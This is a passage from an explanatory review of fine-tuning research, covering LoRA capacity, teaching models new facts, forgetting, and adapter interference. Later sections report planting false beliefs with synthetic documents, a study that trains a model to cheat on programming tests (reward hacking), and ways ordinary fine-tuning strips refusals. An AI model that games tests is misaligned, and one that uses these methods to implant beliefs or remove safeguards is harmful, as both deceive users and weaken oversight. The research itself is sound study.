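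An adapter might fail to learn facts because it is too small to store them, in which case a higher rank would solve the problem. If it is already large enough, the problem must come from how the model learns from the training text or from what it loses during training, and a larger adapter would help little.

### How much an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this room by training adapters to memorise random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence holds 704 bits, and neither pretraining nor the other sequences help to predict it. A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, so the number of bits it has memorised is

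m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

If the trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, it needs 64 bits to encode the sequence and has memorised the other 640. Tan and colleagues added up m(x) over the training set and used larger and larger sets until the total levelled off. Their longest runs took 256,000 steps on a small language model with 2.2 million parameters:

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
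|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Vectors placed before the prompt | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The method in the last row is the closest text equivalent of Textual Inversion, and it stores very little. How much a LoRA stores also depends on which layers it is applied to. A language model alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. With almost the same number of parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, but the attention adapter was sensitive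 to the learning rate and might do better with other settings. Rank-1 adapters on all layers of two Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these figures were still rising when training ended.

Tan and colleagues also attached the rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random weights. After 64,000 steps it had stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained network. The gap arose because the random network's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, not because the adapter depended on what the network had learned in pretraining. When training could also adjust a single number that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

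Pretraining does not supply random sequences, so a model that learns to reproduce them shows that fine-tuning can add new information. Storing this information doesn't require any pretrained knowledge. The test doesn't show whether the model can use the information, because it measures only whether the model reproduces each sequence in its original order.

These figures allow a rough estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, a model that hobbyists use. By Thinking Machines Lab's count, a rank-1 adapter for it has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. A birth date takes about 15 bits, which is enough to distinguish 32,768 days, or nearly 90 years. In principle, then, an adapter of the lowest possible rank could hold about 400,000 birth dates.

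In practice a hobbyist should expect far fewer. The calculation leaves out the capacity the adapter would need to tell 400,000 names apart, as well as any damage to the model's other knowledge. The figure of 2 bits comes from training models much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B for a long time on only the data to be memorised. Even a model that can complete the sentence "Maria Lund was born on" may fail when a user asks whether Maria Lund is older than her husband.

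Even so, ordinary fine-tuning data rarely fills an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token, so an adapter that can store 6 million bits could absorb about 6 million tokens, or some 50 novels. In the company's supervised experiments, low-rank LoRAs kept pace with full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on their rank, then learned more slowly. An adapter on the attention layers again did worse than one of the same size on the MLP layers. The original LoRA paper had recommended adapting only the attention layers, and many people followed it, so some hobbyists who concluded that LoRA can't learn facts may have put the adapter on the wrong layers.

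An adapter with enough room may still need to see an isolated fact many times. Tan and colleagues planted invented eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each, among ordinary training questions for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times and which the model had therefore seen 48 times. (Reinforcement learning on the same material stored none of them.)

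### What new facts do to old answers

Pletenev and colleagues tested how many facts an adapter can learn before the model's other answers get worse. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one using several different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer and as highly known if it always did. They then trained rank-1 adapters for ten passes on sets of 1 to 3,000 unknown facts, written as short questions and answers.

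The adapters learned almost everything, including 98% of the 3,000 facts. They had ample capacity, since a rank-1 adapter on this model's MLP layers has about 1.8 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, that is more than 1,000 bits per fact.

Answers to other questions got worse long before that. The unmodified model scored 67.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It scored 68.2% after training on one fact, 61.5% after ten, 66.3% after 100 and 57.9% after 3,000. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of questions on which it chose the single true answer fell from 38.2% to 35.9% after one fact and 30.5% after ten.

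The model's answers to the DBpedia questions suggest a reason for the odd dip on MMLU at ten facts. With so few examples, the model began to give the same answers to all sorts of questions. It answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers fell by half. This mostly didn't happen with larger training sets, which had more varied answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

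The model also stopped declining to answer questions. Before training, it declined 3,189 of them, or 15%, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on one fact it declined 758, and after ten, none. Some of its answers improved because it now attempted questions it could get right. The training examples had unintentionally taught it a style of giving every question a short, definite answer.

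After training on 500 new facts, with one highly known fact added for each, the model no longer gave the right answer to 802 of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. About four in five of these losses involved the same kinds of subject or object as the training facts. Not every loss means the model forgot something. In one example from the paper, the model's answer to where Amir Mokri was born changed from "Iran" to "Tehran", and the scoring counted this as a loss. The researchers also used a fairly high learning rate and didn't test whether stopping earlier would have helped.

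Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested that on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right, which is close to saying that the model couldn't already produce it. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had picked up most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fits the results well:

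accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned to answer. By this formula, when half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, the accuracy of a model trained on such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

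Training on unknown facts alone did much more harm. Accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where places are located made the model worse at saying who founded companies. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge. The loss of refusals in the Llama experiments fits this explanation.

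If the explanation is right, training the model to say when it doesn't know should help, and it does to some extent. When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training did not lower this accuracy. But it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also avoided most of the harm.

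The most useful training examples were facts that the base model sometimes got right. Training on these, instead of on facts it always got right, raised accuracy on other sometimes-correct facts from 60% to 70% without lowering accuracy on the well-known ones. This is a clear case of reweighting knowledge the model already had. The experiments used only one base model and single-sentence questions, so they are weak evidence about training on longer texts.

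### Why rewording works better than repetition

A model can learn to reproduce a sentence without being able to use the fact it states. In the best-known example, *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models learned to complete such statements, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Adding 30 paraphrases of each statement did not help when all of them gave the name and the description in the same order. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

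This is less surprising because the model is trained to predict each token only from the ones before it. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name, without making the name more probable after the title. The model can handle the logic, because it can answer the reversed question when the original statement is in the prompt.

Later work has reduced the problem by adding the missing direction to the training text. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) also trained models on reversed copies of the text, keeping names intact, and this largely removed the weakness on the reversed questions they tested. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put training documents in a model's prompt, had it write out what followed from them, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the enlarged data were much better at reversed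 questions and simple deductions.

Varying the wording of a fact can also change what the model connects it to. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, along with practice questions about some of them, and then tested the models on questions about the rest. When each person had one biography in a fixed wording, the models could recite the biographies but could answer questions about very few of the people in the test. When each person had several biographies, with the sentences reworded and reordered, the models could answer questions about nearly all of them. If a birthplace always follows the same birth date, the model can learn to predict it from the date and the surrounding words. Changing the order of the sentences each time leaves the person's name as the only dependable cue, which is also the cue a question provides.

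Repeating a question and answer ten times, as in the Llama experiments, is therefore a poor way to teach a fact. Hobbyists do roughly the same thing when they train a model on a home-made file of a few hundred question-and-answer pairs. Paraphrasing the questions helps the model learn the pairs faster, but it doesn't show the model other uses of the fact. In Pletenev and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing also led to more training and sometimes more damage. With ten paraphrases for each of 3,000 facts, the MMLU score fell to 44.1%.

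### Teaching a fact with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning goes much further. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of the method so far.

 

The experimenter starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and proposes specific examples of each. It then writes and revises those documents. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 such documents for each claim, totaling about 20 million tokens and costing roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 LoRA on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text, as in pretraining.

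All 24 claims were false, so that the researchers could tell the new beliefs from what the model already knew. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The claims were of four kinds: invented events from after the model's training data ended, invented events from before then, subtle technical errors, and plain absurdities such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

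Varying the training documents helped models use a fact more than it helped them repeat it. Each training set had 40,000 documents, and only the number of different prompts used to generate them changed. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they did much worse on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly.

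Invented conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's, which is the usual practice. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the data, but made up most of the difference after ten. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more.

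This is strong evidence against the hobbyists' rule as a statement about what fine-tuning can do. An event invented for the experiment can't have been in the pretraining data, and the model used it as it would use any other fact. The rule holds up better as advice about effort, since retrieval can supply the same fact with one sentence in the prompt.

### How deeply the model believes it

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of tests to see whether the model believed a claim. They gave it tasks in which the claim mattered but was not the subject, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used linear probes, simple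 classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

The trained model did well on most claims. It used the false temperature in its oven software and defended it in debate. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the belief. A carefully written prompt could also make the original model use a claim in its work, but that model often abandoned the claim when challenged. A model told to pretend the claim was true often abandoned it too, which suggests that the trained model was doing more than pretending. Methods that edit single associations directly in the weights did worse on nearly every test.

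Training failed mostly on the absurd claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More generally, the probability that the original model gave a false claim was a good predictor of how well training would work. Reweighting would produce this pattern, since a claim the model already rates as fairly likely needs a smaller change. But we would expect the same pattern from any learner with other evidence to weigh, so it doesn't settle whether the belief is new.

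Ordinary probes classed most of the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, using a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented recent events and three of the five earlier invented events. Detecting a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because synthetic documents have quirks, including more words that express surprise.

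Training can also make a fact too prominent. A model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS brought it up when asked for advice on careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, and leaving the tag out of the training loss, reduced it further because the model learned to dwell on the subject mainly when it saw the tag. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that measurement is the main problem in this field, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. Results from two smaller models in *What happens when you train models on false facts* illustrate the difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same.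 An 8-billion-parameter model kept those stable but did not always carry the new fact over to related beliefs.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined fine-tuning with something closer to retrieval by trying to train Qwen3-8B to believe any new fact placed in a special tag. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about facts not in its training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. The belief was weaker under repeated challenge than one trained in separately, but the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single false fact had lost.

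An implanted belief can pass all the behavioural tests and still fail to act as a belief during later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that exploiting flaws in a test is acceptable because it helps developers find them. The model endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat on programming tests. Models that learn to cheat in this way can start to behave badly elsewhere too, but a prompt during training that says cheating is allowed prevents most of this. The implanted belief should have had the same effect, but models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without it.

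The method did work when the documents linked cheating to particular ethical stances that the model didn't already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add new associations more reliably than they can override old ones. The absurd claims in the earlier study failed in a similar way, but that failure was visible in conversation, while the one Jose and Stastny found appeared only after more training.

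### Restoring a domain that pretraining left out

Most of these experiments add a few facts about a subject that the model's pretraining data already covered. For example, a model fine-tuned on a false baking temperature has already been trained on text about ovens, flour and Fahrenheit. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested the harder case by removing most of a subject from the pretraining data and measuring how much later fine-tuning could restore.

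Researchers pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models scored much lower than the others on questions about that subject and about the same on unrelated abilities. Because the researchers controlled the pretraining data, this comparison isolates the effect of filtering much better than the Stable Diffusion 2.0 case, where the company changed the text encoder at the same time.

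The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject, and held out more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Suppression usually fails within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, presumably because the knowledge is still in the weights and training only has to make it accessible again.

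The experiment also used far more text than a typical hobbyist's project. Three hundred million tokens is 15 times as much as Slocum and colleagues used to implant one claim, and training on it still did not easily replace what pretraining would have taught. Fine-tuning may still be able to restore a whole subject, since bigASP and Pony show that a long enough run can add a great deal to an image model. The models in this experiment were also small by current standards, and the test questions were a proxy for dangerous knowledge that didn't measure what someone could do with it.

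When O'Brien and colleagues put relevant text in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could still use it to answer questions about the subject left out of their training data.

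## Keeping what the model already knew

When Pletenev and colleagues taught a Llama model 3,000 new facts, its score on the general test MMLU fell by about ten points. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting, even when they are only partial. A model that gains one skill from fine-tuning and loses several others may be worse overall. How easily further training removes a behaviour is also a less reliable sign of how deeply the model learned it than many researchers assume.

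### Why learning one thing damages another

A network uses the same weights for nearly everything it does. Suppose a layer multiplies an input z by the matrix W, and the output should have been t. Write e for the error, Wz − t. If training reduces the squared error ½‖e‖², one step of size η changes the weights to

W − η · e zᵀ

The same layer also has to handle an old input x, which does not appear in the new data. The step moves its output for x by

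−η · (z · x) · e

Here z · x measures the overlap between the two inputs and is zero when they are at right angles. Training on pirate dialogue therefore changes the answer to a tax question to the extent that the two produce overlapping inputs to the layer. The change can be useful if both tasks need the same correction. If it does harm, the training error does not penalize that harm, because the error contains no term for x, and the harm can add up over thousands of steps.

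DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss adds the missing term for one class of object.

### Testing before and after

A language model damaged by fine-tuning may write the user's next message as well as its own, fail to follow instructions about length, make more mistakes in arithmetic, or answer every question in the voice of the character it was trained on. A hobbyist who tests only the new character will miss most of this. It is better to compare the original and tuned models on tasks the fine-tuning did not cover, using the same prompts and settings.

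Researchers mostly use public tests. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday event, WinoGrande whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, ARC-Challenge whether it can answer school science questions, and IFEval whether it follows instructions about the form of its answer. Another common measure is perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

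Small drops may be noise, since a score of about 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. A large drop may overstate the damage, because a model that no longer follows the expected answer format will fail an automatically scored test it could otherwise pass. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt helps show whether the model has lost knowledge or only the format.

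Backward transfer is the usual measure of how well a model trained on several tasks in turn retains the earlier ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task, averaged over those tasks. If a model scores 70% on its first task and 55% on the same task after learning a second, its backward transfer is −15 points.

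### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The best-known comparison is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), who trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on either code or mathematics. For each subject they used both instruction data (73 to 103 million tokens of questions and answers) and up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or code. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

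After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on the three old tests. A rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. The LoRA may have forgotten less here only because it changed less. With instruction data for code, however, it scored about the same as full fine-tuning on programming (49.8% against 49.7%) and still forgot less.

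The advantage did not carry over to mathematics. After training on mathematical web pages, the two methods scored almost the same on the old tests, 61.6% for LoRA and 61.3% for full fine-tuning, but LoRA's best score on word problems was only 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning. These web pages caused the least forgetting of any dataset in the study. Biderman and colleagues note that the pages consist mostly of English sentences, so training on them was still similar to pretraining.

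Full fine-tuning also made the model's answers less varied. In 50 attempts at a programming problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, and the LoRA model fell in between. The measure is crude because programs that differ only in spacing count as distinct, but it is an easy check for the single voice that hobbyists want to avoid.

### Intruder dimensions

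Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of LoRA's forgetting in the weights themselves, using the singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The parts are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, so the first few contain the directions that the layer amplifies most.

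Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing directions slightly, while LoRA often adds a new one near the top of the list. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They found intruder dimensions in LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning.

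They then multiplied the top intruder in each matrix by a number below 1, without further training. In one mathematics model, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting, and that the model can keep the new skill when they are much smaller.

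Damage from intruder dimensions can build up over several fine-tunes. When the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row and merged each LoRA into the weights before starting the next, it forgot earlier tasks faster than a fully fine-tuned model did, especially at the lowest ranks. LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning on a single task if the learning rate is high, so hobbyists can't assume it is safe.

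In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derive a threshold for each layer from its original singular values and predict that an intruder will appear when the adapter's strongest direction exceeds it. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over roughly 350 to 385 directions, leaving each one 100 to 200 times below the threshold, while LoRA concentrates a similar amount of change in a few directions.

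The formula predicted the critical strength to within a factor of two for 82% of layers, and did about as well on six adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face. The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every layer its adapter's median measured value scored 83%. But using the median requires measuring the adapter first, and it can't identify which layers are at risk. The formula does this fairly well.

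### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained dozens of copies with different settings on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost almost none of their performance on these benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a good deal. This was true even though the reinforcement learning had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

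To find out why, they built a toy task in which a small network looks at a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. Suppose the starting network answers "4" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the network and reinforces the correct ones. In the ideal case, it removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio of the other two, ending at 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8". SFT with "8" as the label every time ends at 1 for "8". Both networks are now always right, but the KL divergence from the starting network is 0.51 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The reweighting formula also gives the first result when the penalty β is close to zero.

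The network had first learned to recognise clothing as well as digits, so Shenfeld and colleagues could measure how much of its ability to recognise clothing it lost. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the Qwen models, divergence accounted for 71%.

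The strongest evidence comes from a test that gave SFT the correct labels closest to the starting network's own answers. SFT then forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, on the science questions, a version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers preserved old skills about as well as one that also penalised wrong answers. Training on the model's own outputs is evidently what protects old skills. A hobbyist can imitate this by having the model write many answers and training it on the good ones, provided that it sometimes produces a good one. Because these methods rely on what the model already does, they are also limited in what they can add.

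Later studies have weakened the claim in two ways. First, models can still forget a lot when trained with reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier work often used tests so old that the model could have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and CPO is their own.

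| | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average on the five tasks at the end | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The two standard reinforcement learning methods lost 11 and 14 points, less than the 22 lost by SFT but far more than earlier results had suggested. CPO records which weights changed most during each task and penalises further changes to them in later training.

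The other weakness is that a small divergence on the new task does not guarantee a small change in scores on old ones. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on a set of prompts can change by no more than the average of √(2 · KL), with the divergence measured on those same prompts. A divergence of 0.005 would allow a change of up to ten points. Luo and colleagues found that penalising divergence on the new task reduced learning without reliably reducing forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether this divergence predicted forgetting in two models with seven to eight billion parameters. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on the other, although each comparison included only six models.

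### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is gentler training. Xie and Alanwar trained a rank-256 LoRA on mathematics for Mistral-7B, the most fragile model in their main comparison, and then retrained it with either half the learning rate or a smaller α, the constant that scales the adapter:

| | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text | HellaSwag | Mathematics word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
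| Before training | – | 62.6% | – |
| Usual settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |
| Smaller α | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |

Lowering the learning rate had no downside here, because the usual settings were too aggressive for this model. Halving the rate made almost no difference on a Qwen model that had forgotten little to begin with. If the rate is too low, the model won't learn the new task in the time available.

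Training for fewer steps also helps. In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, forgetting generally grew with training time, but going from two passes through the data to four raised the score for full fine-tuning on mathematics questions only from 64.1% to 64.2%. A dataset of facts may still need the extra passes, because isolated facts take many repetitions to learn.

Some methods limit changes to certain weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to weights that matter for old abilities, which reduced the loss of those abilities by about four percentage points but made learning slower or less complete. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT changes the last layers most and suspect that most forgetting happens there. When they trained only the middle layers of one model, it solved 37.5%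 of mathematics word problems, compared with 28% for an ordinary LoRA. This shows that the middle layers are a good place to learn, but it is weak evidence of how much the model forgot.

Replay mixes old training data into the new. It supplies the term for x that the training error otherwise lacks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old and one new kind of behaviour. SFT on new examples alone eventually eliminates the old behaviour, whereas SFT on a mixture with 20% old examples keeps it at 20%. (The same analysis finds that reinforcement learning keeps old behaviour without replay, but it gives reinforcement learning a target that already includes that behaviour. As *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out, the comparison depends on the targets as well as the methods.)

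Real models share skills between tasks, so a small amount of replay may protect a disproportionate amount of what the model knew. If old data makes up a quarter of the mixture, the extra examples make the run a third longer. Getting the old data is harder, since most developers of open-weight models don't publish what they trained on. O'Brien, whose *Deep Ignorance* experiments tested filtered pretraining data, suggests assuming that the training data included most of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In online comments, he says he is surprised how often safety researchers leave out replay and then struggle with incoherent models.

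After training, a LoRA user can still weaken the adapter by multiplying its update BA by a factor s below 1. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on ordinary text with a mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B at several strengths. Perplexity was 6.3 at half strength, 7.2 at full strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times, which made the model useless. Increasing the strength of a rank-16 instruction adapter on Qwen over the same range raised perplexity only from 6.6 to 7.8. The safe range evidently varies a great deal between adapters. Weakening an adapter also weakens whatever it was meant to add, so the user has to test both the model's original abilities and the new ones.

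Merging combines the weights of several models into one, most simply by averaging them. Averaging a LoRA-tuned model with its base is the same as running the adapter at half strength, because ½W + ½(W + BA) = W + ½BA. Averaging two different fine-tunes halves the changes each one made.

### Why two adapters interfere

Suppose two rank-1 adapters each work as intended on their own, and both change the same output of a layer whose input is a pair of numbers. Adapter 1 responds to the direction (1, 0) and adds 2 to the output when the input is (1, 0). Adapter 2 responds to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and subtracts 1 when the input is (0.6, 0.8).

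When both adapters are loaded, their corrections add. The two directions overlap by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. An input of (1, 0) now gets 2 from adapter 1 and −0.6 from adapter 2, or 1.4 in total. An input of (0.6, 0.8) should get −1, but adapter 1 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the total is +0.2, the opposite sign from the correction adapter 2 was trained to make.

Averaging doesn't fix this, because halving both corrections turns +0.2 into +0.1, which still has the wrong sign. Turning down only adapter 1 would help, but it would also weaken that adapter's own effect. The interference would disappear if the two directions were at right angles, but people who train adapters separately can't arrange that. *SeqLoRA* (2026) calls the same effect "crosstalk" when it occurs between concepts added one after another to an image model, and tries to reduce it by keeping their directions at right angles.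 Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend against combining adapters for different tasks.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers use post-training to make models refuse harmful requests, but models can forget this behavior as easily as anything else they have learned. Hobbyists have removed refusals from many open-weight models at little cost, and people can also weaken them by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies from 2023 to 2025 in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data made models less safe.

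One explanation is that harmful requests have much in common with harmless ones. Nearly every example in ordinary instruction data shows the assistant doing what the user asks, so training on harmless requests may also make the model more likely to comply with harmful ones. Pletenev and colleagues saw something similar in their Llama model. After learning only ten facts, it stopped saying that it didn't know an answer. Other researchers have found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the weights, so later training would have less to undo.

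The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) studies models that take spoken input and reports that fine-tuning them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers chose recordings likely to have this effect, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user should expect.

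### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general cause in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program for compressing text. As in the memorisation tests, more probable text takes fewer bits to encode, so training a model to predict its data also trains it to compress them. Because the model has limited capacity, it saves the most bits overall by fitting the largest dataset best. They consider a model trained on a very large pretraining set, a much smaller alignment set and a small amount of new data. They derive that, as the new data grow, compression of each older set worsens in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than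 the alignment set, compression of the alignment set worsens about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same pull.

The proof needs both the size difference and an assumption about how probability is spread over the texts in each dataset. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The size difference alone isn't enough, because if the three datasets had no text in common, adding new data would reduce the probability of every older text by the same factor. The theory also describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Real models train on them in sequence, so the theory leaves out the effect of which came last.

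In their first experiment, they saved three versions of a model during SFT and collected answers from each. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier answers were easier to predict.

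In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

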